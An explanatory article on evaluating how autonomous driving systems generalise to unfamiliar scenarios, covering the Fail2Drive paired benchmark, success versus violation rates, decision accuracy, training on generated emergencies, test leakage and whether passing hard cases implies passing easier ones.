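Suppose a driving system commits a violation in 13% of familiar cut-ins and 28% of unfamiliar ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the unfamiliar cut-ins also happened in heavier traffic, some of those 15 points would be due to the traffic. A *paired design* avoids this by matching each unfamiliar case with a familiar one that differs in only one respect. For example, a motorcycle cuts in instead of a car, while the road, speeds and distances stay the same.

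Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 10 have a violation in both cases, 18 only in the unfamiliar case and 3 only in the familiar one. The gap in violation rates is (18 − 3) / 100 = 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 23.5 points. Two unrelated sets of 100 cases with the same violation rates would give an interval of 4 to 26 points.

A system can be unsafe even if the gap between its violation rates in familiar and unfamiliar cases is small. One that crashes in 60% of both has no gap, so testers need to report the two rates as well as the gap.

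Cases can be unfamiliar in two ways. A *new sample of a known scenario class* might be a cut-in with a starting gap of 23 m, when the training data had gaps of 20 m and 25 m. A *new scenario class* might be a horse running onto the road. Developers who test on a random tenth of their data measure only generalisation to new samples of known classes, because the other nine tenths contain the same classes.

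### Fail2Drive

Most CARLA benchmarks reuse the scenario classes on which developers train their systems. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) introduced a benchmark with 17 new classes. It has 200 short routes in 100 pairs. The two routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and destination, but one uses a standard CARLA scenario or none, and the other introduces something unfamiliar.

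The researchers tested seven learned driving systems, each with three random seeds. The table shows the share of routes each system completed successfully.

| Driving system | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
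| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Average | 63.0% | 48.0% | 15.0 | 22.8% |

The paper's main result, an average drop in success rate of 22.8%, is the average of the relative drops. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, explicitly gives the formula as the change in the score divided by the score on familiar routes. The average drop is 15.0 percentage points.

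Which system seems to generalise better depends on whether the drop in success rate is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. UniAD lost half as many percentage points as TransFuser++ but had a larger relative drop, because it started from a much lower success rate. TransFuser++ was the most successful system on unfamiliar routes, although four of the other six had smaller drops in percentage points.

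#### Success rate and violation rate

The success rate is not one minus the violation rate. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which also uses Fail2Drive, explains that a route counts as successful if the only infractions are driving too slowly or leaving the lanes of the planned route. A system can therefore fail without doing anything dangerous, for example by getting stuck, running out of time or taking a wrong turning. It can also succeed despite an infraction that other testers would call a safety violation, such as straying into the wrong lane.

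The results in *TrajWAM* (2026) show how far apart the two rates can be. The driving system succeeded on 166 of 220 routes (75.5%) and failed on 54 (24.5%). On the failed routes, the most common problem was leaving the planned route, which happened on 21. The system hit another vehicle on 13, or only 5.9% of all routes. *TrajWAM* also has a stricter rule for success than *AutoAgent0*, which allows the car to leave its lane. In *TrajWAM*, 5 of the 54 routes failed because the car did so.

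The average failure rate in Fail2Drive rose from 37% on familiar routes to 52% on unfamiliar ones. This 15-percentage-point rise is the generalisation gap for failures of all kinds, so the gap for collisions alone could be larger or smaller.

#### What the systems had learned

Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the new scenario classes into four groups. The table below covers the four systems that did well on familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0). The score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score.

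| Group | Example | Average relative drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Distractions that the car should ignore | Roadworks beside the road | 4% |
| Unfamiliar reasons to slow down | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle | 34% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | The road is completely blocked, so the car has to wait | 54% |

Some failures suggest that a system had learned to recognise CARLA's standard objects rather than whether the road was blocked. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, got a perfect score at standard roadworks. Its score fell to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it, the scores of all four systems fell from about 100 to zero,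 including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance and can detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

A higher violation rate does not always mean that a system failed to recognise something. SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% when stickers or snow partly covered the signs. It still recognised the signs but stopped further from the line, which CARLA penalises.

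#### How well the pairs match

In some pairs, the unfamiliar route is also harder. Routes with a completely blocked road, a wall, or pedestrians walking in the lane are each paired with the same road when empty. These are three of the four classes in the "unfamiliar behaviour" group, which has the largest drop. Waiting at an obstacle is harder than driving along an empty road, even for a system that has practised it. An empty road is a suitable partner for routes with distractions, because the correct driving is the same on both.

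A better comparison for the wall would be an obstacle that blocks the road just as completely but appeared in the training data. CARLA's standard scenarios contain no such obstacle, so developers would first have to add one to the training data.

Impossible routes would also inflate the gap. To check that a new scenario can be solved, Gerstenecker and colleagues provide an expert program that drives by fixed rules and is given the exact position of everything. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the unfamiliar ones, so nearly all the routes can be solved, though not necessarily by a car that relies on cameras.

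A failure by the expert is weaker evidence about whether a scenario is possible. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested a similar expert on a lane partly blocked by a vending machine. The expert hit the machine in every run, although their measurements showed there was always enough room to pass. Testers who relied on the expert would have discarded all these cases as impossible.

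#### Results since April

Newer systems do better on the unfamiliar routes. *RoG-DAgger* (August 2026) reports a success rate about 11 points higher than SimLingo's. Its training includes the moments just before an expert has to take over. The resulting system slows and stops when the road is blocked, whereas SimLingo often drives into the obstacle.

In November, *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reported gains in success rate on Fail2Drive. The system combines a learned driving model with hand-over rules and separate driving skills, such as getting past an obstacle. The researchers revised the rules and skills using records of the system's Fail2Drive runs, so the final version was no longer being tested on unfamiliar routes. They did not use another benchmark, Longest6, for these revisions. One model's driving score on Longest6 rose from 25 to 52 out of 100, so part of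 the improvement carried over to routes not used in development.

### Varying one factor in small steps

Comparing two routes shows whether performance drops between two situations, but not where the drop begins. Bulat and colleagues therefore vary one factor at a time. In one test, the ego vehicle has to pass between two parked cars. The gap shrinks in 12 steps from 3.64 m to zero, and the vehicle should stop if the gap is less than 2.30 m.

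One curve shows how often the system tries to get through a space of a given width, and a second shows how often it gets through without touching anything. Where the first curve is well above the second, the system keeps trying to get through spaces where it can no longer avoid a collision. SimLingo tried to get through at every blocked width and hit the cars in all 12 of those runs, while TransFuser++ stopped in all 12.

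CARLA's driving score rewarded the wrong behaviour here. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2 and TransFuser++ only 40.6, because pushing past the cars completed more of the route. Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, *decision accuracy*:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\bigr].$$

A system that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5, so a system must judge when to stop to score higher. Across several such tests, the expert program scored 0.74 and the best learned system scored 0.60. Systems that reliably stopped for a blocked road rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic when turning left, so learning to stop for obstacles did not generalise to waiting for moving cars.

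Whether a gap is labelled blocked depends partly on a chosen safety margin. A 2.07 m gap counts as blocked, even though the ego vehicle is 1.84 m wide and physically fits through it. PlanT 2.0 drove through that gap three times without contact. Bulat and colleagues exclude such runs from the decision accuracy instead of counting them as mistakes.

### Training on generated dangers

Developers can try to reduce violations in unfamiliar emergencies by adding artificial emergencies to the training data. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns recordings of ordinary driving into editable 3D scenes. It moves one of the recorded cars onto a collision course with the ego vehicle, then calculates a path that avoids the crash by braking or swerving. The new camera images and the safe path become a training example.

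One study trained two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 generated scenarios mixed with 100 real ones. It then tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator that places the ego vehicle on a collision course. Each version of a planner completed 2,000 runs.

| Planner | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, stationary car | Collisions, from the side | All collisions |
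|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, trained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, trained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 24.5 percentage points, or 46.5% in relative terms. It also had nine additional path shapes to choose from, based on the generated manoeuvres. Adding these shapes without the training raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training. UniAD's rate fell by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

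The distance between the planned path and the reference path did not reliably indicate how often a planner crashed. On 20 generated scenarios held out of training, UniAD's error three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 m to 1.99 m, yet it crashed almost as often as before in NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive's error rose from 1.97 m to 2.39 m, although it crashed much less. A planner that swerves left when the reference path goes right has a large error but may still avoid the crash.

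SparseDrive's error on ordinary recordings also rose, from 0.95 m to 1.62 m. Its everyday driving may have become worse, or only less like the human driver's. NeuroNCAP contains only emergencies, so it cannot show which of these happened.

The test measures a fairly narrow kind of generalisation. NeuroNCAP creates its images with different software from that used for training, so SparseDrive had not just adapted to the look of the training images. But both sets of scenes come from the nuScenes recordings, and the training already included head-on and crossing cars. The result is therefore evidence about new examples of familiar types of scenario. It does not show how SparseDrive would respond to a cyclist or pedestrian, since every generated danger was a vehicle.

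The figure of 28.2% is probably also a little too favourable. SparseDrive performed best in closed loop after the second of five rounds of training and then got worse, so the researchers used the version from the second round. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they describe, so they may have chosen that version using the same test on which they report its performance. Choosing it on a separate set of scenarios would have avoided this.

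### When test cases leak into training

*Test leakage* happens when information about the test cases influences the training or choice of a system, and it can be hard to spot. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) describes a case in the simulator MetaDrive. Tetteh and Fleming had trained driving systems by reinforcement learning and reserved seeds 10,000 to 10,019 for testing. But according to their account, MetaDrive chooses a scenario by taking the remainder when the seed is divided by the number of scenarios. With the default of 100 scenarios, the reserved seeds gave scenarios 0 to 19, which were part of the training set.

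Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of scenarios to 10,000 to fix this. But the rule they give produces the same remainders as before, so the test would still use scenarios 0 to 19. The change may still have helped if training now drew on 10,000 scenarios instead of 100, since any particular scenario would then rarely have come up in training.

Before the change, both the new method and a standard one had "catastrophes" in about 40% of runs. Afterwards, the new method's rate on the medium-difficulty roads was 26%, while the standard method's was 41%. The new method's lower rate was unexpected because leakage normally makes a system look too good, so it is unclear whether the leak explains the original result. Testers can guard against such errors by comparing the scenarios instead of assuming that different seed numbers produce different ones.

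#### Wide intervals

The new method uses a model trained on images and text to recognise danger before a collision. The next table compares it with the standard method on supposedly unfamiliar cases. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

| Test | Catastrophes, standard method | Catastrophes, new method | Interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
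| Racing track with barriers | 2% | 8% | −2 to +13 |
| Reaching a target among hazards | 7.5% | 5.0% | −9.2 to +3.3 |
| MetaDrive, easy | 30% | 35% | Includes zero |
| MetaDrive, medium | 41% | 26% | −26 to −5 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 33% | 31% | Includes zero |

Only the medium MetaDrive test shows a clear difference. Even there, the true improvement could be from 5 to 26 points, and the 100 runs per method came from only five trained copies of each system. Tetteh and Fleming report that the method did not help on the easy and hard roads. They suggest that it works best when danger is visible for several moments before a crash, as when a car merges, but one successful test is not enough to confirm this.

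The definition of a violation is also lenient. On the racing track, the simulator adds one point for every time step in which the car touches a barrier or cone. A run with more than 25 points counts as a violation, and one with more than 100 counts as a catastrophe. The simulator runs at 25 steps per second, so a car can scrape along a barrier for a full second without a violation.

#### Safe because it hardly moves

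On the racing track, the standard method had few catastrophes because its car made almost no progress, which Tetteh and Fleming call "degenerate safety". Neither this car nor the one trained with their own method had learned to drive an unfamiliar track. The standard method averaged 0.10 points on the unfamiliar tracks for driving along the course. Tetteh and Fleming describe their method as the only one that makes substantial progress, but it averaged 0.07 on the same tracks, compared with 31.8 in training.

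The training score may be misleading. During training, the new method awards extra points when the camera image resembles a description of good driving, such as a car centred on the track. Under the formula, even an image with no similarity to the description can earn 0.05 points per step, or 50 points over 1,000 steps, before the method reduces the bonus for unclear images. If the training score includes this bonus, a car could have earned much of it while standing still.

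A car that freezes in unfamiliar surroundings can have a negative generalisation gap. If it commits violations in 10% of familiar runs but stops at the start of every unfamiliar one, its violation rate might fall to zero, giving a gap of −10 percentage points. Measuring progress reveals the problem, as with the nearly stationary car in the DriveVLM-RL experiments.

### Does passing a hard case mean passing an easier one?

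Testers cannot run every unfamiliar case, so they often concentrate on the hardest. If a car avoids a crash when another car cuts in 14 m ahead, it seems safe to assume that it would also avoid one at 30 m. Li and colleagues call a driving system *rational* if this assumption holds, and they tested whether it does.

This requires a precise definition of "easier". Let $\text{Safe}(t)$ be the set of all the ways in which the ego vehicle could drive safely through test case $t$. Case $t'$ is at least as easy as case $t$ if

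$$\text{Safe}(t) \subseteq \text{Safe}(t'),$$

which means that everything that is safe in $t$ is also safe in $t'$. In the cut-in, any braking that avoids a crash with a starting gap of 14 m also avoids one with 30 m, so the second case is easier. The definition does not rank every pair of cases. A cut-in with a larger gap but a slower car ahead may be safer for one way of driving and more dangerous for another.

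Li and colleagues applied this to the give-way situations described earlier, at junctions, merges and lane changes. A case is easier when the approaching car, or the stationary car beyond the point of conflict, is further away. The researchers ran cases near the calculated limit at which the ego vehicle can still go first, along with easier and harder ones.

The study covered four modular systems (Apollo, Autoware, CARLA's autopilot and LGSVL) and four end-to-end systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). For each system and scenario type, the table shows the share of test cases in which the system drove unsafely after passing a harder case. It includes only the systems and scenario types with such failures.

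| Driving system | Design | Scenario type | Unsafe in an easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merge | 4.9% |

All four end-to-end systems had such failures, but only one of the four modular systems did. A system missing from a row may still be inconsistent. MILE and Transfuser never completed a lane change in these tests, so they had no passes to draw inferences from.

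Failures near the limit were much more common. Systems often set off when they should have waited, and Transfuser did so in 71.5% of cases at junctions with give-way signs. Testers expect to find these failures in hard cases. Failures in easier cases are more troublesome because a test suite of only the hardest cases would miss them.

Systems can also be inconsistently cautious. Apollo waited in 12.7% of the merge cases even though it had merged successfully in a harder case. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 m away, but waited when the testers added a second car 10 m behind the first. The second car should have made no difference to a driver merging ahead of both.

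Random variation may explain some of these results. If each case were run once, a system with a 5% chance of failing any case, regardless of difficulty, would fail about 5% of the easier cases after passing harder ones. That is within the range in the table. Repeated runs could distinguish this from a consistent fault. Either way, passing a hard case once would not guarantee passing an easier one.

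#### Starting halfway through

Testers often make a second assumption, that a car which handles a manoeuvre safely from the beginning will also do so when a test starts partway through. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*. If it held, testers would need far fewer tests, because a successful run would cover every situation along the way.

None of the eight systems had this property when accelerating, and only LGSVL had it when braking. Apollo, for example, needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when the test began at that speed than when the test began at 30 m/s and the car had slowed to 27.5 m/s.

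Whether a simulated car starts in a situation or reaches it by driving can decide whether it crashes. In one test, CARLA's autopilot began at 5 m/s with another car 27.6 m away, and crossed a junction safely ahead of it. After the autopilot had driven 2.7 m, its speed was 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 m away. When a new test began with those same speeds and positions, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the cars collided. Its decisions must therefore also have depended on something else, perhaps values the software had stored from earlier steps.

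#### What this does to worst-case tests

Hard cases are an efficient way to find faults, and a failure in one is valid evidence if a safe manoeuvre existed. But testers can't conclude from a pass that the system will also handle easy cases. Suppose 99% of encounters on the road are easy and 1% are hard, and a system passes all the hard cases but fails 2% of the easy ones. A worst-case test would give a violation rate of zero, while the rate on the road would be 0.99 × 2% = 1.98%.

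Testers therefore need a random sample of easier cases too. If a system fails 7.3% of them, the highest rate in the table, 40 cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 1.7%, the lowest rate, testers need about 175. They need this many for each scenario type, because a system that is consistent at junctions may not be consistent when it changes lanes.

Varying one factor in small steps can also reveal such failures, provided that testers look at the individual results. Bulat and colleagues summarise each set of results with a smooth curve, assuming that performance improves steadily as a case gets easier. If a car passes at 2.4 m, fails at 3.0 m and passes again at 3.6 m, the curve may show only a less certain boundary between passing and failing, even though developers most need to investigate the isolated failure at 3.0 m.

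Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving systems to be rational and determinate from the start. For braking and acceleration, they recommend that each step depend only on the current state, so that a test started mid-manoeuvre would agree with one started at the beginning. They find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system, whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit rules. For these systems, a pass is direct evidence only about the case tested, so testers need to support any wider claim with a sample of the other cases it covers.
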